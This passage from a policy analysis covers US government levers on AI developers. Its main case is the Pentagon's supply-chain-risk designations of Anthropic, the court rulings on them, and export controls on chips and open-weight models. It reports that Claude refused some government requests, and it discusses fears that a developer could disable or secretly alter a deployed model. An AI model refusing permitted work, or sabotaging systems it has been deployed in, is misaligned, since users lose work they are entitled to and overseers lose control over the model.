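Governments have acted faster against Chinese models. Texas, New York and Australia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices within about a month of R1's release in January 2025. Congress went further in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems and bars contractors from using that AI in Pentagon work.

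A ban on an app mainly protects data. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, but a copy of its R1 model running on an American server does not. The copy could still have faults that matter to a government, such as censoring answers or writing insecure code, and a vendor might build it into a product without telling the buyer. Agencies therefore need contract terms that cover models inside products as well as apps on employees' phones. These bans are narrower than the import restrictions the US government could place on foreign models, since private citizens and companies can still use DeepSeek.

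### How much is federal business worth?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic could therefore earn at most about $100 million a year from its agreement, at a time when its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year:

$100 million ÷ $5 billion = 2 percent

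By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were together taking in roughly $100 billion a year. If Anthropic earned half of that, the agreement was worth only 0.2 percent of its revenue. Anthropic had also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025, so it evidently wanted federal users for reasons other than immediate income.

The government also buys AI indirectly. A defense contractor may use Claude to write software or build Claude into a product, and the Pentagon can require that contractor to pass conditions on to its suppliers. Mayer Brown (2026) warned defense contractors in March that government customers and larger contractors might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products on covered contracts. A contractor that doesn't want to maintain two systems may then drop the product from its commercial work too.

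Security certification also makes developers reluctant to stop selling to the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received approval under FedRAMP, the federal program for certifying cloud services, at the highest level for unclassified data. Other agencies can rely on that approval, and a bank or hospital may see it as a sign that the product is secure. A developer that has invested this much may accept a condition it would reject for the contract revenue alone.

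A government can damage a company's reputation by accusing it of threatening national security. Private customers rarely have the information to judge such an accusation, so many will take the government's word for it or avoid the risk.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon's version had looser terms than the commercial one. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

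In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

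An operation in Venezuela added to the Pentagon's distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defense contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised the question of whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how its technology was used.

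Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

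Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties within days.

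Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two designations under different laws

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern about attacks on military technology. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers other agencies too. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either law before the Anthropic case, and that use was in September 2025.

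| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon can restrict | Supplies for national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for a wider range of information technology |
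| Who must receive notice | Congress | The supplier, in advance unless the need is urgent |
| Reviewing court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic challenged both designations in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, on March 26 while the case continued. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. These decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Defense contractors could use Claude in work outside their Pentagon contracts.

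In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The government's entire case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, its contract negotiator, had written this one.

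The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

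In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. It concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found no bad motive and did not think the law required one. In his view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about installed models by observing that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one.

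*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, explains that the ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read it alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts.

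Henderson's reading is more convincing than the majority's. Every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so under the majority's definition almost any contractual limit on a product could make its supplier a security risk. The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA where § 3252 has "an adversary". FASCSA requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority weakened that safeguard by letting Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude.

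### Did the government retaliate?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit's reasoning on free speech. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But the Pentagon had given Anthropic a $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

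Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Anthropic had insisted on the same two limits for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling it a security risk. Lin also pointed to a government filing that said Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, so signing the contract would not have removed the government's stated fear.

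The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why a company that sold boots to the Army could not buy a subscription. Lin was reviewing these wider orders as well as the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Both courts could therefore be right about the actions before them, although they viewed the same events differently.

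They disagreed about notice too. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, after the exclusion had begun, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on June 3. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this later hearing made any earlier error harmless. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also lets ministers bar a supplier as a threat to national security, but they must first notify the supplier and then normally wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision. A similar delay would have let Anthropic correct the claim about disabling installed models before its customers heard it.

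Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

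### Refusing a supplier or punishing it

Nobody in these cases denied that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different model.

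The government's best answer is that even if it didn't buy Claude, Claude would remain inside products that contractors sell to the military. An officer who depends on such a product needs to know that it will work, but would have no contract with Anthropic to rely on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government. His argument justifies keeping Claude out of some military systems, and perhaps all of them. The Pentagon could do much of this through ordinary contract terms, without labeling an American company a security threat.

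The label is dangerous because it discourages other developers from setting limits. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers could gain from its exclusion. Developers also face contradictory pressure from the administration, which penalized Anthropic in March for restricting Claude too much and in June for failing to secure its newest models against misuse.

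The government's conduct makes the security argument harder to accept. By April, news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. Officials would hardly give sensitive work to a company they expected to sabotage its product, though they might reasonably trust a model to find software flaws and still refuse to use it in weapons.

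### What did the designations cost Anthropic?

Most of the evidence on commercial harm comes from Anthropic's statements in the California case, which the government largely left unanswered. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

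Anthropic predicted much larger losses if all the measures took full effect. It expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be far more than the Pentagon agreement could bring in:

$2 billion ÷ $100 million a year = 20 times

This forecast comes from a company asking a court for help, but it is plausible because Hegseth's announcement was so broad. Amazon sells cloud services to the military and supplies Anthropic with computing power, so under a literal reading it would have had to choose between the two. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a boycott.

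The losses that Anthropic feared do not appear in its overall results. The government cited news reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June, and Lin replied that her injunction was already protecting the company by then. She was right that revenue in those months can't show what a full boycott would have done. But the injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could evidently grow quickly without the Pentagon's business, so its main risk was losing business with the contractors and suppliers it shared with the Pentagon.

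Contractors may avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the Justice Department told Lin the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a national security system. But Lin later set that designation aside, and the assurances did not concern the one that survives. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a small company, stopping may be cheaper than proving that it never used Claude in its Pentagon work.

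### Have developers changed their models or policies?

The clearest changes have loosened limits on government use. Anthropic built separate Claude models for national security customers and gave up most of its contractual restrictions before the negotiations failed. In 2025, when its commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the company worked with the agency to fix this. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Both won Pentagon agreements later in 2025. No contract required either change, but companies hoping to sell to the military had an obvious reason to make it.

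OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. Still, the quick replacement shows how little one developer can achieve by resisting a government's demands alone.

It is harder to tell whether the "unbiased AI" rules have changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political bias in fall 2025, a few months after Trump's order. The timing suggests the order gave them a reason to publish, but they already had commercial reasons to avoid seeming partisan. Neither company's tests show what its models would have said without the order.

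Vendors have also influenced the government's terms. GSA removed its broadest demand after they objected. Few suppliers offer good commercial AI, and an agency that insists on a clause they all reject cannot buy it.

There is much less evidence that government customers have made models safer for everyone else. An agency could buy only from developers that protect their model weights from theft or let outside experts test their models for dangerous abilities. Because a developer trains one underlying model for many customers, such a condition could benefit people who have no connection with the government. A demand for neutral answers is less likely to affect other customers, because the developer can meet it with a separate government version.

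### Developers that don't sell to the government

A purchasing condition can influence only developers that want the contract. Moonshot and DeepSeek can't expect to sell to the Pentagon, so American agencies can't pressure them by withholding contracts.

An American developer can also give up government business, as Anthropic was prepared to do. A startup with no government customers may never have to meet the conditions, and a developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no product for an agency to inspect. A contract could require the developer to disclose or test its internal models, but a company with many private customers might decline to sign.

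## Which lever works on which problem?

Each lever acts on a different party, so the best choice depends on who controls a dangerous model and what that party still needs from others. For example, an American company launching a hosted model needs customers, while a Chinese company training a model needs chips.

### A hosted model with dangerous cyber abilities

Suppose an American developer finds, a month before launch, that its new hosted model can break into well-protected networks. Release rules suit this case best, because the developer can still add safeguards and change them after launch. The federal review is voluntary and California cannot require approval, but the European Commission can restrict the model's access to the European market.

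The Commerce Department could act faster by sending an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. But such a letter blocks foreign users whatever their purpose, so an American criminal would keep access unless the company switched the model off for everyone. Reddie sees the June order as part of a shift from regulating models to regulating who may use them and for what. That shift leaves companies to monitor users and judge their intentions, even though their commercial interests may conflict with the public interest.

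A narrower approach would control particular model outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the debate over chips and weights has obscured how export law applies to what a model writes. Such rules would need care. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export regulations intended to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

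The other levers do little here. Chip controls do not restrict an American company's data center in Texas. A broader chip tariff would raise the company's costs whether or not its model was dangerous. Intellectual property law gives nobody grounds to stop the launch, though it might later help the company act against a rival that distilled the model. Agencies could refuse to buy an untested model, but federal business is a tiny share of a leading developer's revenue, and current purchasing rules do not require cyber tests.

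Most evasion would come from users, who can lie about their identity or split an attack into requests that each look harmless. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organization, argues that policymakers overrate chip restrictions and should pay more attention to cloud services, programming interfaces and identity checks. Its argument is strong for hosted models, because every request passes through the company's servers.

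### A Chinese model about to become downloadable

Beijing is the only government with direct authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Ten days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, President Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. China's main regulation on generative AI already requires the state to treat them as equally important, so officials could use it to justify stricter rules if they wanted them.

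Other governments may have only days to respond between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, according to Lawfare. Eleven days is too short for a distillation lawsuit or a trade negotiation. A threat of sanctions could work in that time, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Sanctions would worry Alibaba more than a laboratory with few foreign assets. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Once the weights are published, no sanction, court ruling, import ban or procurement ban would remove copies from private machines.

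Chip controls act mainly before publication, by limiting the computing power available for training. Afterwards they can limit how many copies a company runs, but a small user needs very little hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them is enough:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

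The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is equivalent to about 758 H200s, or 94 eight-chip servers. If each server runs one copy of a model, a Chinese company could run 94 copies without triggering the license requirement, and each copy could serve many users at once. A criminal group needs only one copy, and it can rent the server in a country where the limit does not apply.

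### Can export controls still reduce open-weight risks?

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. This claim is narrower than those either side of the debate usually makes. It implies that officials should identify what a developer or user still needs from someone under their authority, rather than try to control the published file.

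Applied to a Chinese developer like Moonshot, that test gives different results at each stage:

| Stage | What the developer or user needs | Can export controls withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of advanced chips | Partly, despite smuggling and renting |
| Distillation | Answers from American hosted models | Doubtful in law, though the hosts can block accounts |
| Publication | A website that will host the file | No, since sites outside American control can host it |
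| Use | One server for a large model, or a laptop for a small one | Hardly, except for use on a large scale |

Restricting training chips is therefore the best remaining way to limit the development of a large Chinese model. BIS could also require American developers to get a license before publishing a model's weights, though a developer could challenge this requirement under the First Amendment.

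Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published soon after DeepSeek-R1's release, opposes export licenses for open-source models on practical grounds. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Thieves and intermediaries could still pass copies on, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends assessing each model's risks before release and limiting the most dangerous models to vetted researchers. This approach would work better than sorting users by nationality, but it requires authority over the developer, and the U.S. government has none over the Chinese developer Moonshot.

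A broader objection is that export controls cannot determine which country leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt models. Just Security accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment impose real costs and delays. But it argues that American restrictions on open models would send universities, startups and governments to Chinese ones, because many of them cannot afford to train a model and cannot depend entirely on a hosted one. It expects leadership to depend on where engineers want to work and whose technology other countries adopt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

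This objection is convincing about leadership, but it does not refute Khawam. Chip controls could still delay a dangerous downloadable model by several months, even if most of the world's startups build on Qwen. It is a stronger objection to restricting American open models, which would lose users without preventing Chinese developers from publishing similar models.

### A foreign developer training on rented chips

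Suppose a Chinese company is renting thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia for a large training run. Chip controls suit this case best, because the November rule on renting applies to training runs of this size. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers American chips even inside a foreign-made computer, no matter how little of the computer's value they make up. It also applies to whoever has the chips now, including anyone who wasn't part of the original sale.

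The rule gives BIS leverage over the data center's owner, who will want more chips later. Existing large services have until February to get a license, so a training run already under way could finish before then. The developer could also hide its ownership or rent chips in the United States. Enforcement may also fail for political reasons. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, cites reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

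The rule applies based on where a developer has its headquarters, regardless of what it is training. A French or Indian company could rent the same chips without coming under the limit, even if its model was dangerous and poorly guarded. The rule therefore helps keep China behind but does little to prevent careless development elsewhere.

Malaysia has more direct authority over the data center than the United States does, so the United States could use a trade deal to ask Malaysia to inspect data centers and require tenants to identify themselves. Negotiating the deal could take longer than the training run, but the deal would still apply to later runs.

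Release rules would have little effect until the developer wanted to offer its model in a market that requires testing. An intellectual property claim would depend on proof that the training data included copied material, regardless of where the chips were. Procurement contracts could require operators like Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services to the US government and run data centers abroad, to screen tenants worldwide, but a Malaysian operator with no US government customers could ignore that requirement.

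### An internal model at an American company

Most release rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. California requires reports on the risks of such use but cannot stop it.

President Trump and six AI companies addressed part of the problem on September 29, 2026, by signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is better suited than a pre-release test to models that no customer will ever use, because an audit can cover them. But the accord is voluntary,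 so a company can leave it when the audits become inconvenient.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law that would place evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. These evaluators would be harder to mislead than inspectors who see only a finished report, though the company could still keep them away from particular projects. Congress would first have to pass the law, which could take years.

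Procurement could work sooner, because the Pentagon could require tests of internal models when it renews its agreements. But it could only work for developers that still want Pentagon contracts.

BIS could also use export law to disrupt work on an internal model within hours, by requiring a license to share the model's weights with the developer's foreign employees. But this would restrict staff based on their nationality, and their American colleagues could continue working on the model without testing it.

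Chip controls do not limit the company's computing power at home, and American data centers are exempt from the chip tariff. Trade-secret law may even make scrutiny harder, because it helps the company keep information about the model secret. Officials could learn that the model exists through a domestic rule on compute, such as a duty to report large training runs, but they would still need access to the model to test it.

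### Substitutes or complements?

Chip controls limit how many models a rival can train and how many copies it can run, but they do not involve testing those models for danger. Release rules can require such tests, but only from developers within a government's jurisdiction. The two policies can make each other more useful, but they are not substitutes.

Holding back a dangerous American model protects its potential victims only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Recent estimates put Chinese models about four to eight months behind, so chip controls that lengthen this lag also lengthen the benefit of the release rule. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to H200 sales, would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times to 12 times what Chinese companies can use. If effective compute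 grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier estimate of the Chinese lag, that doubling would add:

ln 2 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.32 years, or a little less than four months

Rhodium Group also compares strict controls with a more transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The difference by 2030 depends mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

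| China's chip production | US advantage in 2030, transactional policy | US advantage in 2030, strict controls | Extra lag from strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 6.7 months |
| Expands quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 2.8 months |

The last column applies the same formula, which has overestimated the measured lag so far.

These extra months matter for proposals to slow American development. Each of the 60-to-90-day waits Amodei suggests could use up two to three months of the lead. Doubling the compute advantage would add enough time to cover one such wait but not several. This is why Amodei wants to hold "the line on export controls" while American companies slow down. According to Rhodium Group, his reasoning is that the United States can risk slowing its own developers only if China slows down too.

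A July 2026 article in Lawfare rejects both halves of this reasoning as fallacies: that denying technology to rivals keeps America ahead, and that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. The article is right about the second claim when it comes to testing. A few weeks of tests use up little of a lead measured in months, and they may prevent accidents that would delay a company for longer. But the delays from repeated slowdowns add up.

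Some critics would replace chip controls with supervision by AI providers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail and recognize that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A provider can block a suspicious customer faster than BIS can write a rule. But a person running K3 on a private server has no provider, so this approach does not address the problem that Khawam wants to reduce.

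The levers can also interfere with each other. Washington would need Beijing's help to stop the release of a dangerous Chinese model, but Beijing sees chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. That gives Beijing less reason to restrict open models at Washington's request, though it might still do so for its own security. Some cooperation has survived so far. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

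Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described chip controls and transparency laws as ways to keep options open, and wrote that they "are not enough". That is fair, because chip controls provide time that someone still has to use for testing and better security.

### Safety conditions on chip access

A government that controls chips could offer them only to buyers that follow certain practices. The AI Diffusion Rule was a large-scale attempt to do this. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its aim as giving advanced chips and models to buyers and countries that accepted "safety and security mitigations". Approved data centers would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS dropped the rule eight months before that date, so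 there is no evidence of how well buyers would have complied.

The current conditions for H200 sales to China deal with security and supply. They require a laboratory to test the chips but don't require any testing of the models that buyers train on them.

Security conditions are easier to enforce than safety conditions. An inspector can examine a data center's locks, network and access records, and count its chips. Enforcing safety conditions also requires knowing which models a tenant trains, what those models can do and where else the tenant has copies. The data center's owner may not know any of this. A tenant could submit an early version of a model for testing and keep training it, or finish training it on chips that BIS did not license.

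The larger enforcement problem is that BIS loses most of its leverage once the chips are delivered. It can fine a buyer or refuse the next order, but the chips it has already approved keep running for years. BIS could keep more leverage by approving a large order in installments, with each one depending on the results of inspections and model tests. This would suit the Gulf states, which want regular deliveries of new chips, but not China, which would be unlikely to accept American inspectors.

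Researchers have also proposed chips that sign a record of the work they do. An inspector could use these records to find a large training run that a developer had not declared. The records would show how much computing the run used, but someone would still have to test the model to learn what it can do.

### Scoring the levers

The scores below are rough judgments, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). A high score for evasion means the lever is hard to evade, and a high score for cost means it is cheap. Export orders on models have their own row because they work differently from chip controls.

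| Lever | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Evasion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules | 3: cover developers that want a regulated market, but miss most internal use | 4: can act before launch once a law is in force | 4: officials can relax a test, but nobody can recall published weights | 2: developers can keep a model internal, publish it abroad or decline a voluntary review | 4: testing is cheap for large developers but harder for small ones |
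| Chip controls | 3: cover foreign developers that need advanced chips, but not American ones | 2: installed chips keep running for years | 3: BIS can lift a rule in a day, but a rival's new chip industry remains | 2: buyers smuggle chips, hide their owners or rent in the United States | 2: suppliers lose sales, and China can restrict rare earths in return |
| Export orders on models | 2: cover American developers, one at a time | 5: take effect within hours | 4: access can return quickly, but foreign customers' trust may not | 3: a full shutdown is hard to evade, but users can switch to another model | 1: a shutdown also cuts off harmless users and defenders |
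| Trade measures | 3: can influence host countries and chip buyers, but hardly affect internal models | 2: deals take months to negotiate | 3: governments can end a tariff or deal, but cannot easily recover delivered chips | 2: goods can take another route, and partners can break promises | 2: broad tariffs would raise American developers' costs |
| Intellectual property law | 2: covers copying, whether or not the model is dangerous | 1: lawsuits take years | 3: an appeal can undo a ruling, but a company must retrain a destroyed model | 2: distillers use false accounts and resellers | 3: legal and licensing costs hurt startups most |
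| Procurement | 2: covers companies that want government business | 3: agencies can stop buying in days, but new clauses take months | 4: agencies can buy again, though a security label may do lasting damage | 2: developers can decline the contract or make a separate government version | 3: conditions are cheap to write, but agencies may lose good suppliers |
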